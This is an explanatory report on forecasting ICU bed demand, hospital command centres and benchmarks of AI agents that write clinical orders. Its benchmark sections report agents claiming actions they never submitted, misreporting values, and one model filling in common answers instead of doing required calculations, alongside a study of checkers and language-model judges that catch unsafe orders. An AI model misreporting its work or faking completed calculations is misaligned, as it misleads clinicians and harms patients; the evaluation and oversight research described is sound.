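The convenient assumption of independence fails when one cause affects many patients. For example, a respiratory virus might be spreading through the hospital on one day in five. On those days the eight probabilities rise to 0.98, 0.92, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. On the other days they are 0.88, 0.77, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Averaged over all days, each patient has the same probability as before and the expected number of beds is still 3.0, but the expected number is 5.0 on outbreak days and 2.5 on other days.

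| Beds set aside | Chance they suffice, independent patients | Chance they suffice, with outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 71% |
| 4 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% |

The variance rises from 1.14 to 1.98. Four beds are still enough at the 80th percentile, but a hospital that plans for the 90th now needs five. The chance that five beds are too few rises from about 1% to almost 7%. A model can be perfectly calibrated for each patient and still badly underestimate the chance of unusually high demand. If the hospital knows that an outbreak is under way, it should use the outbreak probabilities, because four beds would then be enough only about a third of the time.

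*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (Yang, Feelders and Siebes, 2026) applies the same calculation to nurse staffing. The October study simulated a 30-patient ICU using records from MIMIC-IV, the research database behind several of the benchmarks for database questions. A model estimated each patient's probability of needing a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, within 24 hours. The staffing formula summed these probabilities to get a mean, treated patients as independent, and set the number of nurses at the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, rounded up. This covers demand about 90% of the time if demand follows a bell-shaped distribution. Nurses needed two hours' notice and worked eight-hour shifts.

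| Staffing rule | Staffing cost | Nurse-hours short | Nurse-hours idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected demand only | 19.9 | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| Expected demand plus buffer | 27.2 | 14.8 | 72.4 |
| Full method | 23.4 | 16.6 | 46.3 |
| Respond to actual demand | 33.9 | 14.4 | 120.6 |

Compared with planning for the average, the full method reduced shortages by more than a quarter and cost 18% more. Whether it is better than the plain buffer depends on how much a shortage costs. The choice of prediction model hardly mattered. The average shortage stayed between 15.0 and 16.6 nurse-hours across three models.

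Oddly, the full method's formula shrinks each probability by raising it to the power of 1.2 before adding them up. For the eight surgical patients, this would reduce the expected number of beds from 3.0 to about 2.7. Well-calibrated probabilities would therefore produce an underestimate, and part of the buffer would be used up making up the difference.

Yang and colleagues also simulated a surge in which many patients deteriorated together. Over the 24 hours they show, their method left the unit 24 nurse-hours short, compared with 35 when managers only reacted to demand. This result comes from a single surge, and the formula still assumed that patients deteriorate independently. The study also counts each patient who needs a vasopressor as one unit of demand for staff, which is much simpler than a real nursing roster.

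*CPAS* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) describes an older planning tool that dealt with the shared cause explicitly. The researchers built it with NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, during the first wave of Covid-19. It worked in three steps.

1. An epidemic model forecast each hospital's daily Covid admissions. The rate of spread in the model depended on how much people were moving about, and users could enter their own assumptions about future lockdowns.
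2. A second set of models estimated each patient's risk of needing intensive care on each day after admission.
3. A simulation generated future patients, sent some of them to intensive care according to their risks, and repeated the process many times to produce a range.

In late March 2020, a central London hospital with an almost full ICU needed to know how many more patients to expect by mid-April. CPAS forecast 35, with a range of 20 to 50, and 42 came. Planning for exactly 35 would have left the hospital seven beds short. The hospital correctly decided that it could cope by converting general wards. The developers chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show that the ranges were reliable in general.

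### After the forecast goes live

A forecast can pass a prospective test and then get worse because patients, treatments or working habits change. This is called drift, and a hospital has to monitor for it as long as it uses the forecast. Missing data can look like drift. Hunter and colleagues attributed the drop in performance in the live test mainly to the half-empty forms, because their models had performed steadily across eight months of old records.

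Drift affected the emergency forecast at the same trust. Before the pandemic, the forecast's average error was 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for the hospital's usual method, a six-week rolling average. With models trained on pandemic data, the error was 4.2, but the hospital was admitting fewer patients, so the error as a share of admissions rose from 17% to 30%. The rolling average was now only slightly worse than the forecast, at 4.9. King and colleagues responded by making one part of the forecast, the time patients wait before admission, depend only on the latest six weeks of data. When the hospital opened a same-day care service that changed how its emergency department worked, they retrained the models on records from about that time onwards.

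CPAS went further and retrained every model daily. Its developers also tracked performance on a dashboard to catch gradual changes in the patient population and sudden faults in the incoming data. Data faults are a particular danger when an agent supplies the inputs, because if the agent enters a census of 25 when the correct count is 22, the forecasting program will calculate from 25.

The direction of drift matters as much as its size. When Yang and colleagues made every probability 30% too high, shortages fell from 16.6 to 14.5 nurse-hours, but staffing cost more. Making every probability 30% too low raised shortages to 30.3 nurse-hours. A hospital should therefore track whether its forecasts are too high or too low on average, as well as how far off they are. It should also decide in advance how bad the errors must get before staff go back to the old booking system. The 2026 review *Clinical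 AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about ownership and reporting, but few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Emergencies and departures

The surgical forecast covers only one of the three predictions in the 24-bed unit's sum. For emergencies, King and colleagues' method includes both patients already in the department and those who have not yet arrived. It estimates the number yet to arrive from past arrivals at the same time of day, the season, and whether it is a weekend, then combines the distributions for the two groups. The group has since released its software as an open-source package, which King, Gillham and colleagues (2025) describe in *patientflow*. UCL CORU's *4c Predict demand* shows how the hospital uses it to forecast emergency demand for each clinical service over the next eight hours. These forecasts cover beds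 across the whole hospital, so an ICU would need its own version.

Good forecasts of departures are harder to find. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) comes from November and simulates what happens to ICU patients hour by hour. For 670 patients not used in training, the average simulated stay was 2.92 days and the average real stay was 2.80. Within 14 days, 92.1% of the simulated patients left the unit alive, compared with 89.9% of the real ones. The simulation was much less accurate about treatment. In it, 44.2% of patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% in reality. Even the accurate averages do not establish that the model can predict whether two patients or four will leave today.

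A hospital could extrapolate from past bed counts instead of predicting the three numbers separately. *Feasibility of forecasting future critical care bed availability using bed management data* (Palmer, Manataki and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on eight years of daily figures from one 12-bed children's ICU in Scotland. The target was free beds plus expected departures minus expected arrivals, essentially the same sum as for the 24-bed unit. The data are far easier to obtain because they include no information about individual patients.

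On the final test data, the average error was 1.31 beds one day ahead and 1.48 beds at both one and two weeks. In a 12-bed unit, an error of more than one bed is often enough to make a full unit look like it has room, or the reverse. The best model had an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether at least one bed would be free the next day, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Simple linear models predicted the number of beds as well as neural networks did. The study was entirely retrospective, which is a serious limitation given the London result. Late paperwork may affect its counts less than it affects assessment forms, but only a live test would show this.

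### Should the language model make the forecast?

An agent could skip the forecasting program and have its language model predict the number. Makkuni and Joshi tested something close to this in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (April 2026). For each of 60 Pennsylvania counties, they gave GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) the last eight weekly Covid-19 hospitalisation figures and asked for the next one.

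The researchers compared the forecasts with those of several standard methods. The simplest repeats last week's figure. Exponential smoothing extends the recent trend and gives more weight to newer weeks. A regression known as ARX combines last week's figure with the number of ICU beds, the number of Covid patients on ventilators, and Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

The researchers also built a hybrid, HybridARX. GPT-5 predicts only next week's values of the three outside measures, and the regression uses those values to forecast hospitalisations.

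The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true figure, for counties with few, moderate and many hospitalisations.

| Method | Few | Moderate | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| ARX | 35.7% | 31.2% | 26.1% |
| HybridARX | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 came close to the simple methods but was not the best in any group, and in the counties with many hospitalisations it did worse than repeating last week's number. It may also have had an unfair advantage. The prompts named the county and the dates, and the figures come from the pandemic, years before the model's release, so its training data could have included some of the answers.

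The hybrid improved on ARX in all three groups, and Makkuni and Joshi conclude that language models are most useful inside a structured forecast of this kind. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because ARX has to estimate five coefficients from eight weeks of data, which makes it easy to beat. The hybrid also did worse than both of the simplest methods in every group.

None of the methods could consistently anticipate a change in direction, which is when a hospital most needs warning. Their forecasts typically turned about a week after hospitalisations did. The methods also produced single numbers without ranges, so a manager who wants the 80th percentile cannot get it from them. The paper describes the hybrid as better calibrated than ARX, but it measured bias, the average tendency to forecast too high or too low.

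Newer language models may well predict better than GPT-5 did, and an ICU has much richer data than eight weekly totals. But the hospital also has to test and monitor the forecasts, and it can keep one version of a conventional program fixed while it does so. A language model's forecast can vary between runs on the same inputs, and a new model version would need a new period of silent running. For now, the agent in the 24-bed unit should run a tested forecasting program and report the distribution it returns, instead of producing its own number.

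The hybrid suggests a way to use a language model in the London forecast. On the day before surgery, about half of the booking and assessment data were missing, but a letter or clinical note may already mention that the anaesthetist wants an ICU bed. A language model could search for such remarks and pass them to the forecasting model as an extra input. None of these studies tried this. It would need its own silent running, because a misread remark would look the same in the forecast's input as an anaesthetist's actual decision.

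## From forecast to resource decision: hospital command centres

A forecast helps patients only if someone acts differently because of it. In some hospitals, this happens in a command centre, a room or team that uses live data, and sometimes predictions, to manage beds and transfers. Silent running cannot test this step because nobody acts on the forecasts. Hospitals and vendors report large gains from command centres, but an English evaluation with a comparison hospital found no clear benefit.

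### Bradford and its comparison hospital

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed NHS hospital, opened its command centre in late 2019. Staff watch a wall of screens that update about every three minutes and show free and blocked beds, patients waiting to move and unfinished discharge tasks. They ring wards, reassign beds and chase late discharges. The software, from GE Healthcare, applies fixed rules to the hospital's records. Bradford's experience therefore shows what happens when staff act on live data and alerts, and is only indirect evidence about acting on a statistical forecast.

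*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) is a publicly funded evaluation of the command centre. Several researchers worked at the trust's research institute, so the evaluation was more independent of the supplier than of the hospital. The team spent 78 hours observing staff, held 19 interviews, and analysed records from January 2018 to August 2021. For comparison, they used the trust that runs Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, 15 miles away, which had no plans for a command centre when the study began.

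The researchers used an interrupted time series analysis. They estimated the trend before the changes began, then measured how far each later phase departed from it, adjusting for Covid. The table shows results for the phase after the centre opened, from December 2019 to April 2021, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Change at Bradford | Change at comparison trust |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, % of emergency admissions | −1.3 points (−1.8 to −0.7) | −1.3 points (−2.4 to −0.2) |
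| Readmissions within 72 hours | −2.0 points (−3.0 to −1.0) | +3.6 points (2.7 to 4.5) |
| Sepsis after surgery | +1.3 points (−0.3 to 2.9) | No data |
| Length of stay | −1.7 hours (−10.3 to 6.9) | Not analysed |

Mortality fell equally at Bradford and the other trust. Bradford did better on readmissions, but almost two thirds of the difference comes from a rise at the other trust. Bradford's own readmissions had also dropped during a general patient-flow programme that began ten months before the first screens appeared. Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023) analysed the effect of the technology alone in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* and found no significant change in any safety measure.

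The mortality estimates also depend heavily on the projected trend. In the final phase, the model estimates Bradford's improvement at 2.5 percentage points, although the starting rate was only 1.5%. A rate cannot fall by more than its own value, so the estimate must be relative to a projected rise that did not occur.

Results for patient flow were mixed. In *The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality*, Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023) found that emergency patients waited 9.7 minutes less for assessment after the centre opened, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation grew by 53 minutes. They advise hospitals not to assume that a command centre will improve flow or data quality. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that average ICU stays rose from 91 to 108 hours, though Covid may account for much of the increase.

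These findings do not prove that the centre failed. The pandemic arrived within months of its opening, and the comparison trust visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre. The interval for length of stay includes a reduction of ten hours, a substantial benefit on an average stay of 77 hours. Staff believed the centre had helped them through the pandemic and credited their new ways of working more than the software.

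### The gains that hospitals report

*The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) gives a much more favourable picture. CARE stands for capacity optimisation, adequate workforce alignment, resource coordination across hospitals and equitable access to care, and the review collects examples of command centres improving each one.

| Hospital or system | Reported improvement | Source the review cites |
|---|---|---|
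| Bradford | 90% fewer misallocated beds; early discharges up from 35% to 54% | Trade-press case study |
| Johns Hopkins, US | Emergency patients assigned a bed 38% faster | The hospital's news service |
| Tampa General, US | 20,000 excess patient-days removed | The hospital |
| Humber River, Canada | Capacity equal to 35 more beds | The hospital, through GE HealthCare |
| Saudi public hospitals | Stays 27% shorter; surgical waits 60% shorter | The health ministry |
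| South Tees, England | 22% more operations | NHS England |

Where the review describes a comparison for these figures, the comparison is with the same hospitals at an earlier date. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the command centre from the effects of other changes over the same period. Without the comparison trust, for example, Bradford's fall in mortality would have looked like a success for its command centre.

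The review's main external comparison is between Oregon, where ICUs spent 16 days under stress during the pandemic, and the national average of about 500 days. But Covid hit some states harder than others, so a gap that large cannot be attributed to a command centre. Some of the adoption figures are also questionable. The review cites the same GE HealthCare document for a worldwide total of roughly 300 hospitals with command centres and for 308 in Saudi Arabia alone.

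Varghese warns against reading these results as causal and notes that hospitals often open a command centre alongside other reforms. He does not cite the Bradford evaluation, which had been published more than a year earlier. The two sets of Bradford figures can both be true, since a hospital can discharge more patients early in the day without shortening their stays. An older review, *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, found strong support for centralised management but called the literature sparse. One of its favourable results, shorter emergency visits at Mount Sinai in New York, also comes from a before-and-after comparison.

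### Why an accurate forecast may not help

The forecast for the 24-bed unit was 22 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 23 patients by evening. Suppose every number is right, but the two emergency patients arrive before noon, the three surgical patients need beds by 15:00, and the four departing patients wait until 17:00 for beds on ordinary wards. At 15:00 the unit needs 22 + 2 + 3 = 27 beds, so it is three short even though the evening forecast was correct.

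An hourly forecast would reveal the problem, but somebody would still have to get the four patients out sooner. At Bradford, senior nurses tried to speed up discharges by visiting wards with confirmed discharges from about 09:00. These visits achieve little if the ordinary wards are full too. Staffing sets a similar limit, because two days' warning of a shortage gives the manager no new options unless the hospital can call in another ICU nurse.

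Staff may also distrust the screens, sometimes with good reason. Johnson and colleagues found Bradford staff writing figures from the command centre and the live systems side by side on a paper form. Nurses had found a quicker way to record transfers that did not properly trigger the transfer message, so the bed board was wrong until the hospital retrained them. An agent that counted patients from those messages would have made the same error.

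Some interviewees suggested that wards delayed updating their records because the command centre would respond at once by sending another patient. Wards have a reason to delay, since an accurate entry brings them more work. A hospital can therefore make its data less reliable by acting on them.

### How acting on a forecast spoils its evaluation

Suppose the agent predicts 25 patients for 24 beds, the manager postpones an operation, and the evening census is 24. The record now contains a forecast of 25 and a result of 24, which looks like a false alarm even though the warning led the manager to prevent a shortage.

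Over many days, this can make a good forecast look worse than useless. In the invented example below, the forecast warns of a shortage on 20 days out of 100, and the manager prevents each one by postponing surgery.

| Forecast | Days | Shortages if nobody acted | Shortages in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| No warning | 80 | 4 | 4 |

The forecast would have caught 16 of 20 shortages, but because the manager postponed an operation after each warning, shortages appear in the record only on days without a warning. The four days on which postponing was unnecessary look the same in the record as the 16 on which it was right. Routine monitoring would therefore make the forecasts appear too high, and a model retrained on this record could wrongly associate crowded operating lists with a low risk of shortage.

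The hospital can limit the damage by saving each forecast before anyone sees it, recording what the manager did in response, and measuring demand for beds instead of occupied beds, so that a postponed patient still counts. This only partly solves the problem, because nobody knows whether that patient would have gone to intensive care.

A stronger method is to show managers the forecast only in randomly chosen weeks. The weeks when it is hidden show how accurate it is, and comparing them with the other weeks shows whether seeing the forecast reduces cancellations and waits for ICU beds. Managers may miss useful warnings while the forecast is hidden, but this is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the warnings help.

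### Letting agents set the priorities

Even with a perfect forecast, the hospital has to decide how much more harmful a missing bed is than an idle one. The earlier calculation treated it as four times as harmful. An agent could propose this ratio instead, and would do so faster than a committee of surgeons, nurses and patients.

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether such answers are stable enough to use. In their October study, three agents running on a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers converted the ratings into weights that add up to one, and scored each possible schedule as

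score = *w*₁ × waiting/120 + *w*₂ × idle/60 + *w*₃ × overtime/60,

with all times in minutes. The schedule with the lowest score wins.

At first the ratings were sensible. All three agents rated waiting as more important when the clinic description showed longer waits, and each gave more weight than the others did to the criterion that matched its role. This held in all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition.

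The agents then saw one another's scores and revised their own over three rounds. After that, the role difference clearly survived in only three of the 12 combinations and had reversed in six. When the agents also exchanged arguments, it survived in one and reversed in three. In the last two rounds of argument, 96% of valid replies cited another agent's point, but over all three rounds, only 9% of valid replies about clinics with long waits cited the waiting time. A plain mathematical average necessarily preserved all 12 differences, because it moves the scores closer together without changing their order.

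The choice of weights changed the schedule. The table compares two schedules for the same seven patients. One uses the average weights the agents reached by argument after reading about clinics with long waits, and the other uses those they reached after reading about clinics with heavy overtime.

| Waiting | Idle | Overtime | Score, long-wait weights | Score, overtime weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
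| 23 min | 25 min | 16 min | **0.257** | 0.263 |
| 50 min | 15 min | 6 min | 0.284 | **0.255** |

With the overtime weights, the second schedule is ahead by only 3%. Boresta and colleagues also tried a cautious method, which picks the schedule with the best worst-case score across the full range of weights the agents gave. It chose the first schedule under both conditions. The cautious method and the average weights led to different schedules in ten of 16 comparisons.

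In a second experiment, agents chose between ways of running an emergency department that traded shorter waits against fewer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. Knowing the waits and opening hours as well as the order improved predictions of the agent's choices on new pairs in only two of six combinations of model and role.

Larger models may give steadier answers. But the researchers never compared the agents' weights with those of real patients or staff, so even stable weights might be wrong.

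A manager can check how much the ratio matters for the ICU. If the eight surgical patients from the earlier example are treated as independent, any ratio between about 2.3 and 11.8 leads to holding four beds. If an agent's ratio fell from 4 to 2, the unit would hold three beds, and the chance of running short would rise from 8% to 30%. It is safer for the hospital to set the ratio and for the agent to report how much the ratio would have to change to alter the advice.

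### Trying out a policy on simulated patients

A hospital can also test a rule in simulation before putting it into practice. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) places simulated patients from a learned model in a virtual ICU, where the researchers set the number of beds, the staffing and the order in which staff handle tasks. To test another policy, they change those settings, keep the patient model fixed and run the simulation again.

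In one experiment, expanding the unit from 16 beds to 64 cut the wait for a bed from about 50 hours to zero. With staffing kept low, however, the average wait for routine care inside the unit rose from about 1.4 hours to between 3.6 and 4.6 hours. A manager who looked only at the census would miss this delay.

The researchers also compared handling urgent tasks first with handling tasks in order of arrival. At low staffing, the urgent-first rule cut the total time urgent tasks waited by 15.8 hours per simulated patient. When they replayed the recorded histories of 128 real patients through the same virtual unit, the reduction was 15.0 hours. The similar results are good evidence that the simulated patients are realistic enough to compare those two rules.

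The absolute numbers are less dependable. For a 12-bed unit, the learned model predicted that 66% of patients would get a bed, while a simpler statistical model predicted 83%. The training records come from one Boston hospital and contain no staff schedules or queue logs, so the researchers had to assume arrival patterns and task durations. A hospital would need to replace those assumptions with its own measurements.

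The model also learned from patients treated under past practice, so it cannot show how a new delay would affect someone's health. For the 24-bed unit, a simulation could compare postponing the third operation at 06:00 with waiting until noon to decide. It could estimate how many operations each rule would cancel and how long patients would wait for a bed, but not how many patients the wait would harm.

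## Writing to the record: tests of agents that place orders

If a hospital gives its agent write access, the agent can carry out its own advice by ordering a test, referring a patient or postponing an operation. Researchers have tested agents on orders and referrals, but hardly at all on changing or cancelling existing arrangements. In the main test, *PhysicianBench* (May 2026), the best agent completed 46% of the tasks on an average attempt, and only 28% on all three attempts.

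### One patient, six checkpoints

PhysicianBench has 100 tasks that Stanford researchers adapted from real cases where a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. Each attempt runs on a separate FHIR server that holds one patient's disguised record. The agent has nine tools for searching the record, four for creating entries (medication orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments and messages) and one for saving files. The server stores whatever the agent creates, so the researchers can check the record itself rather than rely on the agent's account.

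In one task, the agent acts as an endocrinologist. A 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, whose body makes too little of the hormone cortisol, reports fatigue, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace the missing cortisol. The agent has to find the cause of her condition, decide whether the dose is adequate, write a plan and arrange referrals.

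Treatment depends on the cause. In the primary form, the adrenal glands are damaged, and patients often need a second drug, fludrocortisone, to replace another missing hormone. In the secondary form, the glands still make that hormone, so fludrocortisone is unnecessary and can raise blood pressure.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 handled the case as follows.

1. It retrieved the patient's diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and vital signs. The diagnosis entry said only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified".
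2. It searched for more specific diagnosis codes and found none that gave the cause.
3. It found a telephone note saying that she had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent called this note "very informative".
4. It then wrote a plan that diagnosed the primary form and recommended starting fludrocortisone. The plan also raised the hydrocortisone dose to 20 mg and mentioned a possible cardiology referral.

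The agent made 44 tool calls during the run. *PhysicianBench* divides the task into six checkpoints, and the agent passed two. The researchers' account of its errors implies that the two it passed were the new dose and the contingency plan.

| Checkpoint | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the cause, current dose, laboratory results and vital signs | Hybrid | Fail |
| Judge whether the dose is adequate and identify the form of the disease | Language model | Fail |
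| Propose a new dose with reasons | Language model | Pass |
| Create a cardiology referral | Code | Fail |
| Say what to do if symptoms persist | Language model | Pass |
| Write a complete and safe plan | Language model | Fail |

A code grader searches the server for the required entry, such as a referral to cardiology. A hybrid grader calculates the correct value from the record and uses a language model to find the matching value in the agent's text. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and documentation against a detailed rubric. The benchmark has 670 checkpoints, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's checkpoints.

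The failed referral is less clear-cut than the wrong diagnosis. The researchers say the agent named the referral but never ordered it. However, the plan recommends cardiology only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so the agent may have meant to wait. The code grader can't distinguish a forgotten referral from a deliberately delayed one.

### Where the agents failed

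OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best average, at 46.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. The median across the 12 models was about 18%. Both companies have released stronger models since then, so current agents may score higher.

On average, about half of the failed checkpoints were in clinical reasoning, 19% in creating orders, 18% in documentation and 12% in retrieving data. The two best models seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a required detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, so the adrenal case is not typical of their reasoning errors.

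When these two models failed to create an order, they had usually described the right action in their notes without creating the entry. The transfer in the 24-bed unit that the agent recorded but never requested would be this kind of error.

PhysicianBench does not show whether an agent could safely postpone an operation. Its tools create new entries but can't change or cancel existing ones.

### From single orders to whole cases

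An earlier Stanford benchmark, MedAgentBench, introduced this kind of test in January 2025. It has 300 shorter tasks, such as looking up a patient's potassium level and ordering a replacement dose if the level is low. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 85% of the tasks that only required a query and 54% of those that required an action.

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues kept the tasks but redesigned the agent. The original agent had to write raw web requests and often made syntax errors. The new one had a structured tool for each kind of entry, a calculator, and instructions to make a plan and confirm every precondition before acting. Using GPT-4.1, it completed 91% of the tasks.

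The researchers then gave the agent a memory by having a model write a short correction for each of five failed tasks per category and adding these to the agent's instructions. Success rose to 98%. Some of this gain came from learning how the graders interpreted ambiguous requests. For example, one task is to order a new blood sugar test if the last result is more than a year old, but some patients have no result. The memory included an instruction to order the test for them too. A hospital could teach an agent its own conventions in the same way, but the 98% applies to familiar kinds of request, and the agent completed 88.7% of 300 new tasks.

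Several of the agent's errors on the new tasks involved cancellations, which makes them relevant to postponing operations. When the agent had to stop the older of two duplicate heparin orders, it lacked the knowledge to record a cancellation in FHIR. In another case, it had to stop all drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, but it cancelled one ondansetron order and missed a second that named the drug only in free text. Chen and colleagues advise that agents should only recommend starting or stopping a medication and that physicians should make the final decision.

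Current models score close to the maximum on the original benchmark. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for a specialised healthcare model and 93.7% for the best general model in its comparison. Before its specialised training, the healthcare model often chose the right action, but the server rejected the entry because a field was missing or a code was wrong.

Longer cases are still difficult for agents. In *KlinikeBench* (September 2026), an agent succeeds only if it makes the right diagnosis, asks every essential question and completes all the clinical actions. Claude Opus 5.5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks but completed all the clinical actions in only 49.8%. It met all three requirements in 28.8% of tasks, compared with 24.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

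*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of hospital work. Its 75 tasks include reading scans, querying records, auditing data and building predictive models, but not placing orders. In the October version, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. The previous Opus model completed 32.0%, so progress is fast.

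Results for each type of task are more useful to a hospital than the total score. Opus 5.5 completed all six tasks that involved answering specific questions from a patient database, but only four of the eight that required finding every planted error in the data. All six agents were good at building predictive models, and GPT-6 Astra matched or beat the reference models in all 11 of those tasks. An agent may therefore be able to build an ICU forecasting program but still miss errors in the data that the program depends on.

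A completed form is little evidence that an agent did the calculations behind it. When the researchers combined 51 database questions into a single task, the older Opus 5 never did 24 of the calculations and instead filled in the most common responses from its training examples.

### Why an average success rate is not reliability

If errors were independent and each step were right 95% of the time, all five steps in the 24-bed unit would succeed about 77% of the time, and ten steps would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A PhysicianBench task takes 27 tool calls on average. At 95% accuracy per call, the agent would complete only 25% of such tasks, and completing 95% of them would require 99.8% accuracy per call. This calculation underestimates reliability for reading, because an agent can retry a failed search, but it is more realistic for writing, because a wrong order stays in the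 record until someone notices it.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The table compares GPT-5.5's results on PhysicianBench with the results expected if every attempt at every task had the same 46.3% chance of success.

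| Measure | Observed | Same chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 46% | 46% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 57% | 85% |
| All three succeed | 28% | 10% |

The observed figures are much closer together because some tasks are consistently easy for the agent and others consistently hard. It succeeded every time on about 28 tasks, failed every time on about 43, and had mixed results on the other 29. Rerunning the agent and comparing the outcomes could reveal problems in the mixed group, but would be much less useful for the tasks it failed every time.

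A hospital that lets an agent write to the record needs the agent to succeed in all k attempts, because every attempt leaves an entry and nobody keeps only the best one. Success in at least one attempt is useful only when someone can reliably pick out the good attempt, as when a physician chooses among three drafts.

An agent's average score can stay almost constant while its results on individual tasks change. GPT-5.5's average varied by about one percentage point between runs, although 29 tasks had mixed results. In *TeleMedBench* (November 2026), a test of simulated online consultations, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 21.1% over three trials, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. That small spread does not show that the same patients received the right care each time.

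Even an agent with a high success rate will make regular errors at hospital volumes. If an agent makes 20 changes a day and each has a 98% chance of being right, at least one will be wrong on about a third of days.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues looked at the orders themselves instead of the scores in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026). They ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with two small open models, at a low and a higher randomness setting. At the higher setting, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it changed a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose.

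These differences often didn't show in the benchmark's verdicts. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent acted differently across the five runs but failed all of them. It never passed all five runs of a task with orders that differed in content. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways from run to run, but not that strong agents' orders vary when they succeed.

The study also found a flaw in MedAgentBench, which never saves the orders that agents send. It checks only that each request can be parsed and then returns a success message, so an agent whose order would have failed has no reason to try again. The researchers sent the same referral to a real FHIR server at two addresses the agents had used. The server created the referral at one address and rejected it at the other.

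### Checking an order before the server saves it

MedAgentBench saves nothing, so its orders are still proposals, much like orders a hospital's harness has paused for checking. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used this to compare ways of catching bad orders. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, putting one deliberate error in each copy. The table shows the percentage of faulty copies each method caught.

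| Error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Action reported but never submitted | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100 | 0 | 100 |
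| Value misreported | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| All errors | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The benchmark's grader relies on reference answers, which a hospital doesn't have for a new patient. It also missed every skipped laboratory check because the final order was still correct. The other two methods, rules and language models, need no reference answers. The rules caught every missing step, and the language models caught the wrong codes and units that the rules had not covered. Together they caught 97% of the errors.

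That result gives little evidence of how often the combination would block a good order. Ghafouri selected the sample of correct runs partly by whether they had passed the rule-based checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The language models did raise some false alarms. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be right.

The reviewing models' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. With the agent's tool calls and the record's responses, false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it made misreported values harder to catch. A hospital should therefore give a reviewing model the data the agent retrieved, and not rely on the agent's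 explanation.

The choice of model also matters. MedGemma, which was trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models caught all nine.

### A postponed operation

None of these studies tested an agent that postpones surgery, but the same protections can apply to the 24-bed unit. In the earlier example of the late transfer entry, the agent counts 22 patients at 06:00 instead of 21, because nobody enters a 05:40 transfer out until 06:20, and it decides to postpone the third operation. If the agent has write access and no safeguards, it changes the booking at 06:05, and the scheduling system texts the patient, who goes home and eats breakfast.

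At 06:20 the ward records the transfer, and the forecast now shows room for all three operations. The agent can restore the booking in a second, but the patient is at home and no longer fasting, so the operation can't go ahead that morning.

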